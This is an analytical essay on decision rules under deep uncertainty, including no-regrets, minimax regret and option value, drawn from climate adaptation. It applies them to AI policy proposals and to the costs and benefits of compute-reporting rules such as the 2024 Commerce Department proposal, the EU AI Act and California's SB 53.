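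Savage's minimax regret rule can also favour insurance that the no-regrets test rejects. In the first example above, doing nothing has a regret of 8 if the hazard is real, while buying the insurance has a regret of 2 if the hazard is not real. The rule therefore favours buying, without any estimate of probability.

The no-regrets test is closer to another rule, maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best. Applied to gains over having no policy, maximin rejects anything that might lose money. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), Manski considers a planner who knows the value of the status quo and is offered a new policy that might turn out worse. Maximin then keeps the status quo, whatever the evidence in favour of the new policy. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", as Manski notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).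 A government that adopted only no-regrets measures, as the United States proposed in the climate talks, would be using a rule with the same bias.

Maximin gives the opposite answer if the planner applies it to society's total wealth. The worst outcome is then the future in which the hazard occurs, and insurance improves it. Minimax regret does not have this ambiguity, because losses that are the same for every action cancel out. Planners of long-lived infrastructure like minimax regret partly for this reason. Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses it each year to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to begin.

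A choice with small regret can still lead to a large loss. Hallegatte and colleagues describe how Nassopoulos and co-authors chose the size of a reservoir in northern Greece. Across 19 climate models, the best size ranged from 23% smaller to 1% larger than in an unchanged climate, if the planners gave future years the same weight as the present. Choosing by minimax regret limited the cost of a wrong guess to 0.4%. Climate change could still reduce the value of the water supply by up to 30%, because the size of a reservoir does not affect how much rain falls.

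Minimax regret has an odd weakness: adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Here is an invented example.

| Option | Mild future | Hazard future | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A | −1 | +6 | 3 | 6 |
| B | +2 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | +5 | −3 | | 9 |

Without C, the rule selects A, which is insurance. Adding C makes it select B, a no-regrets measure, even though the values of A and B have not changed. This happens because C is the best option in the mild future and so increases the regret of every other option in that future. An option that is never strictly the best in any future cannot have this effect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this restriction among its axioms.

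The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should have no such influence. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Chernoff offered no further argument, and that the rule should be judged by how much welfare people lose by following it. Anderson and Zachary take the problem more seriously, because firms competing for a contract could exploit it. They prove that if an option is the single best one in some future, adding a suitably designed decoy can make it win. A lobby could try the same with policy proposals. Decoys cannot change the result of the no-regrets test, because it compares each measure only with having no policy. For the same reason, the test cannot rank the measures that pass.

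Anderson and Zachary also show that testing projects one at a time can mislead. In their example, two identical projects each have a largest regret of 3 if they go ahead and 4 if they do not, so a planner who considers them separately approves both. When the projects are considered together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so the planner approves only one. The no-regrets test does not have this problem if the benefits of the measures simply add up, because two measures that never lose money separately cannot lose it together. If the measures affect each other, as when a chip registry makes export controls easier to enforce, they also need testing as a package.

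### Lock-in, option value and pathways

A measure can beat having no policy in every future and still be a mistake if it prevents a better choice later. Hallegatte and colleagues deal with this by extending the usual calculation:

extended value = expected net value + value of options created − value of options destroyed

An option is the ability, without the obligation, to do something later. Lock-in destroys options, but a measure can also create them and may be worth its cost for that reason alone.

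The economist Leo Dobes gives two examples in Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* (2011). Hotter air gives aircraft less lift, so an airport may one day need a longer runway. It could buy the neighbouring land now, extend the runway only if necessary and otherwise sell the land. Similarly, a coastal town can prepare the land for a dyke and build it only once the sea has clearly risen enough to require it.

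Suppose the land costs $5 million, the dyke costs $60 million, and the dyke prevents $100 million of damage if the sea rises a lot. For simplicity, assume the town cannot resell the land. These numbers are again invented, and the table is in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Sea rises little | Sea rises a lot | Break-even probability of a large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the land and build now | −65 | +35 | 65% |
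| Buy the land, build only if the sea rises | −5 | +35 | 12.5% |

The land protects nobody until it has a dyke, but if the town does not buy it, a developer may cover it with houses, and a dyke may then be impossible to build at a reasonable price. At even odds, building now loses $15 million on average, while buying the land and waiting gains $15 million on average.

Waiting works only if the town finds out in time. If the sea rose faster than engineers could build, the town would lose the $5 million and still be flooded. Hallegatte and colleagues therefore recommend the method where knowledge will improve and the investment is hard to undo. They add that delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when pollution threatens a species with extinction. A duty to report AI compute may resemble buying the land, since it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system but could let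 a government act sooner. This would help only if the government could recognise the danger and respond in time.

Planners can extend this idea into a sequence of decisions. New, Reckien and colleagues describe adaptation pathways in *Decision Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. Planners link today's actions to thresholds set in advance, and take the next action when monitoring shows that conditions have reached one. A pathway can begin with low-regret measures, but New and colleagues warn that these will generally be too weak over long periods and will not prevent lock-in by themselves. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, by Haasnoot and colleagues, presents one version of the method, which combines short-term actions with a framework for later ones and "signposts" that planners monitor to see whether they need to adapt.

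London's flood defences show how this works. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency checks sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes every five years, and revises its plan for the Thames Estuary every ten. It has several options for the future of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect the city from tidal surges, and does not have to choose yet. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full revision brought the decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for adapting the defences upstream forward by 15 years, to 2050.

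The agency plans to have its chosen option for the barrier in place by 2070, thirty years after the decision. A trigger must come early enough to leave time for the response, which is harder to arrange for AI than for an estuary. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a model that took 10,000 chips to train at one review would take about 41 at the next review five years later. A government that wanted to tighten chip rules in response to new evidence would need to check much more often and have the legal powers ready beforehand.

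### Deep uncertainty and the choice of futures

The break-even probability is useful only if people can judge whether the actual probability is above or below it. Hallegatte and colleagues show how hard this can be, using a proposal to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. The defences would have cost about $20 billion. A first estimate put their expected benefits at $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on the discount rate, so the project looked like a clear waste. They then varied their assumptions within reasonable limits, allowing for more frequent storms, larger losses, people moving in behind the new walls, and an aversion to risk and inequality. The estimated benefits ranged from $0.6 billion to more than $140 billion.

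Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues quote the IPCC's definition of deep uncertainty in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. Any one of these is enough, and AI policy has all three. Researchers disagree about whether alignment is hard and about the chance of a catastrophe, and people differ in how they weigh a small chance of disaster against a cost that is certain.

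The traditional approach, "predict-then-act", is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. Lempert and colleagues report the criticism that this rewards experts for overstating their certainty. Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it and try again. They consider probabilities only at the end. The United States Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to find ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable.

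A robust plan does well enough across many futures, which is a looser standard than the no-regrets test. At a 2010 workshop on investments in the Niger Basin, participants agreed to accept any fall in average performance of less than 20% from present conditions. Analysts then compared the plan with 38 climate projections and found relatively little risk, according to Hallegatte and colleagues. People who set an acceptable loss in advance can include insurance in a robust plan if they consider the premium tolerable.

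Both standards depend on which futures the analysts include. Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary plans for controlling floods and supplying irrigation in a forested valley. Plan X relies on a medium-sized dam. Plan Y has two smaller dams and a little forest management. Plan Z has one small dam, many ponds and earthworks, and extensive forest management. More plus signs mean a better result, and minus signs mean a bad one.

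| Plan | Climate and land use as in the past | Heavier rain, more demand for timber | Less rain, same demand for timber | Less rain, more demand for new forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ++++ | −− | ++ | + |
| Y | +++ | + | +++ | ++ |
| Z | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ |

Plan X is the best choice if the future resembles the past, and it does harm only if rain becomes heavier. All three plans pass the no-regrets test if the planners leave heavier rain off their list, but X fails if they include it.

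Adding a future to the list can only make the test harder to pass. Supporters of a measure therefore have a reason to keep the list short, and opponents have a reason to lengthen it. With a long enough list, nothing would pass, since even leak repair fails in a future where the workmen rupture a gas main and destroy a street.

Manski describes the list as subjective but not arbitrary, since it should rest on credible theory and data. He also points out that it contains only "known unknowns", the futures that somebody has thought of. A measure that passes the test has therefore passed only against the dangers on the list, and experts may all overlook the same danger. Hallegatte and colleagues note that every sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report misrepresented how ice sheets behave, so the range of projections understated the real uncertainty. They advise planners to test projects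 against conditions outside the range of the models.

A fair way to judge rules about chips is to test every measure against the same four futures and hold every claim of backfire to the same standard. Critics should be able to explain who would react, how the reaction would increase the danger, and what evidence suggests it might happen. A measure should not fail merely because a bad reaction is possible, but requiring proof would exclude most of the backfires that matter, because governments rarely announce how they will respond.

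### Five questions for the three measures

1. **Would the measure be worth its cost if the hazard never appeared?** Only co-benefits count here. For compute reporting, for example, the analyst would ask what a government could usefully do with the data if AI remained harmless.

2. **If not, how large is the premium?** It includes the cost of inspectors and paperwork, lost sales and any trade secrets that leak. Dividing it by the damage that the measure would prevent gives the break-even probability, provided that the measure works and does not backfire.

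3. **Could it make the hazard worse?** A measure with a plausible backfire is not no-regrets, unless its other benefits would outweigh the harm even then. Whether it is good insurance depends on how likely the backfire is, and a low premium cannot settle that.

4. **Can a government undo it, and what does it rule out in the meantime?** A reporting rule can have an expiry date. A tracking mechanism built into a chip remains there for the life of the chip, and a rival that has built its own chip factories will not close them because a government lifts its export controls.

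5. **What failure explains why nobody has done it already?** Perhaps each chipmaker would bear the cost of a registry while everyone shared the benefit, or perhaps companies do not want competitors to know how much compute they own. If a measure's supporters cannot name such a failure, they have probably missed a cost.

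## What AI policy writers mean by no-regrets and low-regret

Writers on AI policy mostly use "no-regrets" and "low-regret" for preparations that seem sensible when nobody knows what AI will become. They seldom estimate a measure's value in each possible future before using either term. Their definitions vary about as much as the climate ones did, and only some require a benefit even if the hazard never appears.

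### Preparing without a forecast

On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and national security institutions met in the United States Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a skilled person. The participants disagreed about how to define AGI and when it might arrive, but they largely agreed on the importance of "no-regrets" actions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). These actions leave a government better prepared and informed without requiring confident predictions about AI.

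Participants named one activity in particular as no-regrets: writing plans for misuse and loss of control, and testing them in wargames, so that officials have some practice before a crisis. The Federation then drew up six policy options of its own, which no participant necessarily endorses:

- define advanced AI by what systems can do, with signposts that show when they are becoming more dangerous
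- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems and set safety standards
- expand planning and wargaming
- exchange information regularly with leading AI companies, including reports of incidents
- create a coordinating office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain

These options mostly involve planning, evaluation and sharing information, and none of them restricts who may own or use AI chips.

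The Federation's definition does not mention cost, and a measure that needs no forecast can still lose money. A wargame about an escaped AI system takes up officials' time and teaches them little of use if no system ever escapes, so it is better described as cheap insurance. Testing fits the term "no-regrets" better, because a government that buys AI for its armed forces needs to know whether the software is reliable, even if AI proves harmless in general. Speakers at the roundtable similarly compared AI with weapons, which the government would not deploy without understanding them.

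*Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy research institute RAND, comes closer to the climate definition. It considers which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. But it finds that governments must develop crisis tools long before a crisis, and a tool that is useful only in a crisis is insurance rather than a no-regret investment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, recommend measures that would avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, such as making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Their plan is robust, but it need not bring a gain in every future.

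### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately "pacing" it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded on 6 August with 23 "low-regret" recommendations. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose that any such measure should:

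1. target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible
3. "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits", even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse

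Because of its "or", the third criterion covers two kinds of measure that climate researchers learned to distinguish. A measure can qualify because it is cheap, even if it achieves nothing, which is the Canadian sense of "low-regret". It can also qualify because it delivers benefits, which resembles the IPCC's sense except that the benefits do not have to exceed the costs. Here are three invented measures, in billions of dollars, in a future where the risk never appears.

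| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Net | Meets the third criterion? | Net gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme nobody ends up needing | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | Yes, by low cost | No |
| A useful extension of the power grid | 20 | 30 | +10 | Yes, by clear benefits | Yes |
| An oversized extension of the power grid | 30 | 20 | −10 | Yes, if read literally | No |

Fist and colleagues presumably did not intend to approve the third measure, but neither of the other wordings of the criterion in their report clearly excludes it. In the summary, they require only that a measure "have upside". In the introduction, they are stricter, recommending measures with minimal downside if the risks turn out to be low, or with strong benefits for other important problems.

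The future in which they apply this criterion is also less benign than the mild future, because criminals may still use AI to break into computers even if automated research proves harmless. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, partly because it would help with many AI risks even if AI research were never fully automated. That is a good reason to fund CAISI in the misuse-and-rivalry future, but in the mild future its budget would need another justification, such as helping agencies choose reliable software.

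Eleven of the 23 recommendations directly concern compute. The last column below is an inference, because IFP does not sort the recommendations by which half of the third criterion they satisfy.

| Recommendations | What the government would do | Likely route through the third criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 | Help develop technology to verify how others use their chips, through an industry consortium, test hardware, prizes, a pilot data centre and federal research programmes | Low cost |
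| 12 | Have intelligence agencies locate and monitor foreign compute | Low cost, since the agencies already exist |
| 15, 16 | Tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment and chips | Clear benefits, if a larger American lead over China counts as one |
| 18 | Keep track of chip sales and build a registry from the records | Low cost |
| 20, 21 | Make it easier to build power supplies and data centres | Clear benefits |

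The verification work is a typical example of cheap insurance. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Prizes reduce the cost further because the sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds. Most of this money will have bought very little if the United States and China never want an agreement on AI, but if they do, without good verification they may have to resort to large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

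Power lines look most like a true no-regrets measure. They take about ten years to plan, permit and build, according to a government review that IFP cites, and factories and households could use the electricity if demand from AI fell short. But in the future where alignment is hard and compute is scarce, more power and more data centres could help developers build a dangerous system sooner. IFP answers that a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks. That may be right, but only if American companies use the time for safety. The third criterion doesn't resolve this, because it covers only the case where the risk proves unlikely.

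### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends that governments build their capacity to regulate now and leave most of the rules until later. Winter and Bullock see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can yet tell which rules such a technology would need. But recruiting experts, setting up secure channels for information and drafting legal powers takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence before starting will be too late.

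Winter and Bullock's measures include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They also want rules that a government can update. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. A fixed compute threshold has the same problem, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers, since an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill.

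LawAI's announcement of its essay *Radical Optionality* (2026) describes these as policies that would improve safety without significantly hindering innovation. The essay goes further and calls the burdens on companies "negligible". Its main example is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Most of the work would be in assembling the information on safety tests and security for each email. But leading developers already run such tests, and they did not object to the basic idea when the government consulted them, so the essay's claim is plausible for reporting. Winter and Bullock admit that audits would be more of a burden, and that badly drafted whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets.

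The essay is "radical" about the rest of the cost, which falls on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on keeping their options open. They argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify the money a thousand times over. A measure with a 5% chance of working is worth funding if success would bring more than 20 times its cost. To be worth a thousand times its cost on average, it would have to bring 20,000 times its cost when it worked. For a $100 million programme, that is $2 trillion, which is not an absurd value for avoiding a catastrophe.

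But this reasoning assumes that the measure does nothing in the other 95% of cases. If it also had a 5% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit would be zero, however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should be wary of counterproductive measures, so the disagreement is about which measures are counterproductive.

They also write that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress reached a plateau, so by their own account most of the package is insurance. Bullock (2026) presents the package as an alternative to both leaving AI to the market and imposing heavy precautionary rules, and insurance may well be better than either. But someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely has little reason to support it.

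### Measures that fit several plans

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh tests measures against four strategies instead of degrees of danger. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published the piece as a guest post. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead over China and uses that lead for alignment research. In Plan C, companies race each other, and the leaders are somewhat concerned about alignment. In Plan D, the leading company is not concerned about alignment at all.

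Only a few measures seem good to Marsh under all four plans: a joint committee of Congress to investigate AGI, which could be limited to two years; a chip registry; and preparations for modifying data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh is unsure whether export controls help or harm, because that depends on which plan the world is following.

This is a useful way to find measures that people with opposing strategies could support. But all four plans assume that somebody is close to building very powerful AI, so a measure that does well in all of them may still lose money in the mild future.

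Marsh's method also reveals a disagreement about security. IFP recommends stronger protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and Winter and Bullock consider such protection essential to keeping options open. Marsh agrees that highly secure data centres would greatly reduce theft, but worries that they would also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is building. Better security could also make the race between companies worse, because a company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to race ahead. Marsh takes competitors' reactions into account, and so is uncertain whether a measure that another analysis treats as low-regret would do more good than harm.

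### Powers that grow

All these proposals assume that a government can prepare to act without doing much harm if it never needs to act. The main objection is that governments tend to use the powers they have. An agency that can redefine which models a law covers can also extend the law to companies that the legislature never meant to include. Officials may regulate too early because they have the staff to do it, or use their powers against political opponents.

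The supporters themselves take this seriously. Marsh concedes that bringing more AI experts into government might do more harm than good, by making bad regulation more likely or by helping the executive take control of the industry, but considers the risk minor. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the American Department of War. They say the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, but add that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

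In the mild future, misuse is a pure loss, and the expected damage can easily exceed the budget. Suppose a new authority costs $100 million a year to run, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody misuses it and does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, twice the running cost. These numbers are invented, and the true probability could be far lower, but anyone who calls the cost of capacity negligible has to believe that the probability is far lower.

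#### Narrow scope

The best answer is to choose powers that are hard to abuse. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, and they expect elected politicians to oversee the agencies. An official would find it hard to threaten anyone with a team that tests models or a law that stops companies from sacking whistleblowers. This answer is weaker when an agency can change the scope of its own power, so the flexible definitions in their essay need separate limits.

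Recent history gives some support to both sides. The Biden administration stretched an existing power to cover AI when it based its proposed reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, and some conservatives objected to this use of the law. The next administration soon reversed the decision, abandoning the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

#### Expiry dates

A power with a two-year limit, like the one Marsh suggests for the committee, expires if Congress does nothing, so its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. Otherwise it would stay in force until a majority removed it, even if it had outlived its purpose. This matters because Congress passes few laws. Only 27 of its bills became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock.

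The drawback is that expertise would lapse too. If a competent agency takes years to build, a two-year limit could close it just as it became useful. An expiry date therefore suits a legal power or an inquiry better than a testing laboratory. Congress could also make the agency permanent and let only its powers to compel companies expire.

#### The cost of a rushed response

Defenders of preparation also argue that an unprepared government will do more damage when it finally acts. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* observes that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind past upheavals but mostly failed to plan for their worst effects, and then had to respond in a hurry. IFP fears that a frightened public will demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

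This could help even in the mild future, since people may become alarmed about AI that is not dangerous. Preventing one expensive, pointless ban could repay the cost of better preparation many times over. That is probably the most promising way to show that some of this capacity is truly no-regrets, but the evidence for it is thin. IFP reports that fourteen states are considering statewide moratoriums on data centres, but it proposes to offer local communities payments and other benefits and to protect electricity customers from extra costs. A better-staffed testing agency would not do much for residents worried about their electricity bills. Nor has anyone shown that a prepared government would choose milder rules, which is the point at issue in the objection.

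### Whether governments would use the capacity

Building capacity is worthwhile only if somebody can use it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures would be in the United States. The study, conducted in January and February 2025, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

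The panel rated the desirability and feasibility of most categories as uncertain, and by the third round it had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The experts also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

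Other groups of experts have viewed compulsory measures more favorably. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey on 27 measures. Independent audits before release were among the three that stood out, and more than 60% of the experts agreed that they would be effective in each of four areas of risk. The survey asked whether measures would work and were technically feasible, so its results are compatible with the RAND panel's doubts, since an effective audit requirement may still never pass Congress. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts think voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. If so, the measures that are easiest to adopt may be too weak by themselves.

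RAND's 24 experts gave their opinions in early 2025, and a serious incident could change what Congress is willing to do. But if the experts are right, the case for radical optionality is weaker than it looks. The coastal town's break-even probability of 12.5% for buying land assumed that the town would build the dyke once it was needed. If there were only an even chance that the council would act, the break-even probability would double to 25%.

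## Compute reporting

A reporting duty burdens AI developers less than most other rules, because a company that reports a training run can still carry it out. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department published a detailed proposal for such a duty, with an estimate of the paperwork. These official figures allow a rough estimate of the premium.

### How the 2024 proposal would have worked

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful AI models or owned large computing clusters. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have turned the survey into a standing duty. It covered American companies and anyone located in the United States who, within six months, planned to:

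- carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or
- acquire a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with its machines linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for training runs in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the maximum, so the same run would take about a month. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. At the H100's release price, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³ operations, and BIS planned a separate survey.

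Companies would have notified BIS by email every three months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover:

- current and planned training
- who held the model's weights
- how the company protected the weights and the training process from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons

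After sending the single email that Winter and Bullock describe, a company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The department never finalised the rule. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the 2023 order as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

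### The laws and bills that followed

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

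California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses compute to decide which companies must report on safety, but it doesn't require them to list their data centres. Most of its duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must also send a state agency any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

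According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain much the same requirements, which a federal draft bill then followed closely. All three states have enacted their laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

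Congress has not passed an equivalent. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing for developers above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other serious bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on compute without reports of how much companies use.

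| Rule | Trigger | What developers report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Training plans, clusters, security and test results | Abandoned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | That a model has met the threshold, followed by risk and safety information | Law |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, risk assessments and incidents | Law |
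| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies with higher revenue and AI spending | Safety plans, audits, incidents and an entry in a public register | Since revised, not law |

A government would have learned where the large clusters were only under the 2024 proposal. The cluster reports would also have been the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare them with satellite images and power use, but can't see from outside how many operations were used to train a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

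### The premium

BIS estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It believed that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year.

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic alone spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 15 minutes.

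The official estimate may be too low, because agencies have a reason to understate the burden of their own rules. In its comments, the technology trade association CCIA (2024) argued that quarterly reports would be too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer questions. It also pointed out that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly. The 5,000 hours do not include that work. The table allows for both the possible underestimate and the omitted review work. Its figures are assumptions, except for the 5,000 hours, which come from BIS.

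| Yearly cost | Official hours | Ten times the official hours |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' time, at $200 an hour | $1 million | $10 million |
| 20 government analysts, at $250,000 each | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $6 million | $15 million |

These sums cover compute reporting only. A law that adds yearly audits, as the FRONTIER Act does, costs more and needs its own calculation.

These estimates also leave out the damage from a leak, which could easily be the largest cost. BIS wanted to know how each company protected its model weights, and that information would help a thief steal them. It described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to store it. If there were a 1% chance each year of a leak that did $1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. A government could avoid most of this loss by leaving the security questions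 out of the routine reports and having inspectors ask them on site.

### What the reports are worth if AI proves harmless

In the mild future, the benefits have to come from ordinary uses of the data. The Commerce Department expected the reports to help it decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models the defence industry could rely on, and whether models were secure enough. These uses are plausible, but the proposal did not estimate their value, only the burden in hours.

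Compute reports would usually not add much to electricity planning. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold built from H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling, and nobody can connect a load of that size without telling the local utility. Six months' notice is also of little use for power lines that take ten years to build. The reports could still help when a developer applies to several utilities but intends to build only once, because each utility sees only its own application.

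It would not take much to cover the premium. Suppose the data showed that a project was not going ahead, and a utility could put off building a $500 million power plant for a year. At 7% interest it would save $35 million, enough to pay for the reports for at least two years. (This example is invented.)

However, the utility would probably never see the data. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosing the information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protects companies from leaks but also keeps the reports from the people who could put them to everyday use. Publishing totals would help a little, but five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so even a total can reveal a lot about each of them.

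The same problem limits the value of the reports for economic statistics. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of who owns how much compute, so the reports would only help a government correct those estimates. The corrections may be considerable. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Correct numbers would help economists work out how much AI progress depends on chips.

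Reports could also prevent unnecessary regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. If the evidence is reassuring, legislators might drop a rule that would have cost far more than $15 million a year, but they might also ignore the reports or ask for more of them.

Reporting might bring enough benefits to justify its burden even if AI risks turn out to be mild. There are several arguments for this, but none is yet backed by evidence, and the strongest depends on a government sharing more of the data than the 2024 proposal allowed.

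### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

A compute threshold is supposed to pick out the models most likely to be dangerous, but it works less well each year as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which is towards the low end of the range Barnett cites.

After t years at this rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

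10²⁶ / 6^t.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The compute needed to train such a model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. A little over three years have passed since the 2023 order, so a developer could now match the models it was meant to cover with less than half a percent of the compute.

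The reporting threshold can be defended on the grounds that governments worry most about the newest models and that the abilities of a 2023 model are no longer alarming. As long as leading developers keep increasing their training runs, the newest models will stay above the threshold, even as older abilities can be reproduced with less compute.

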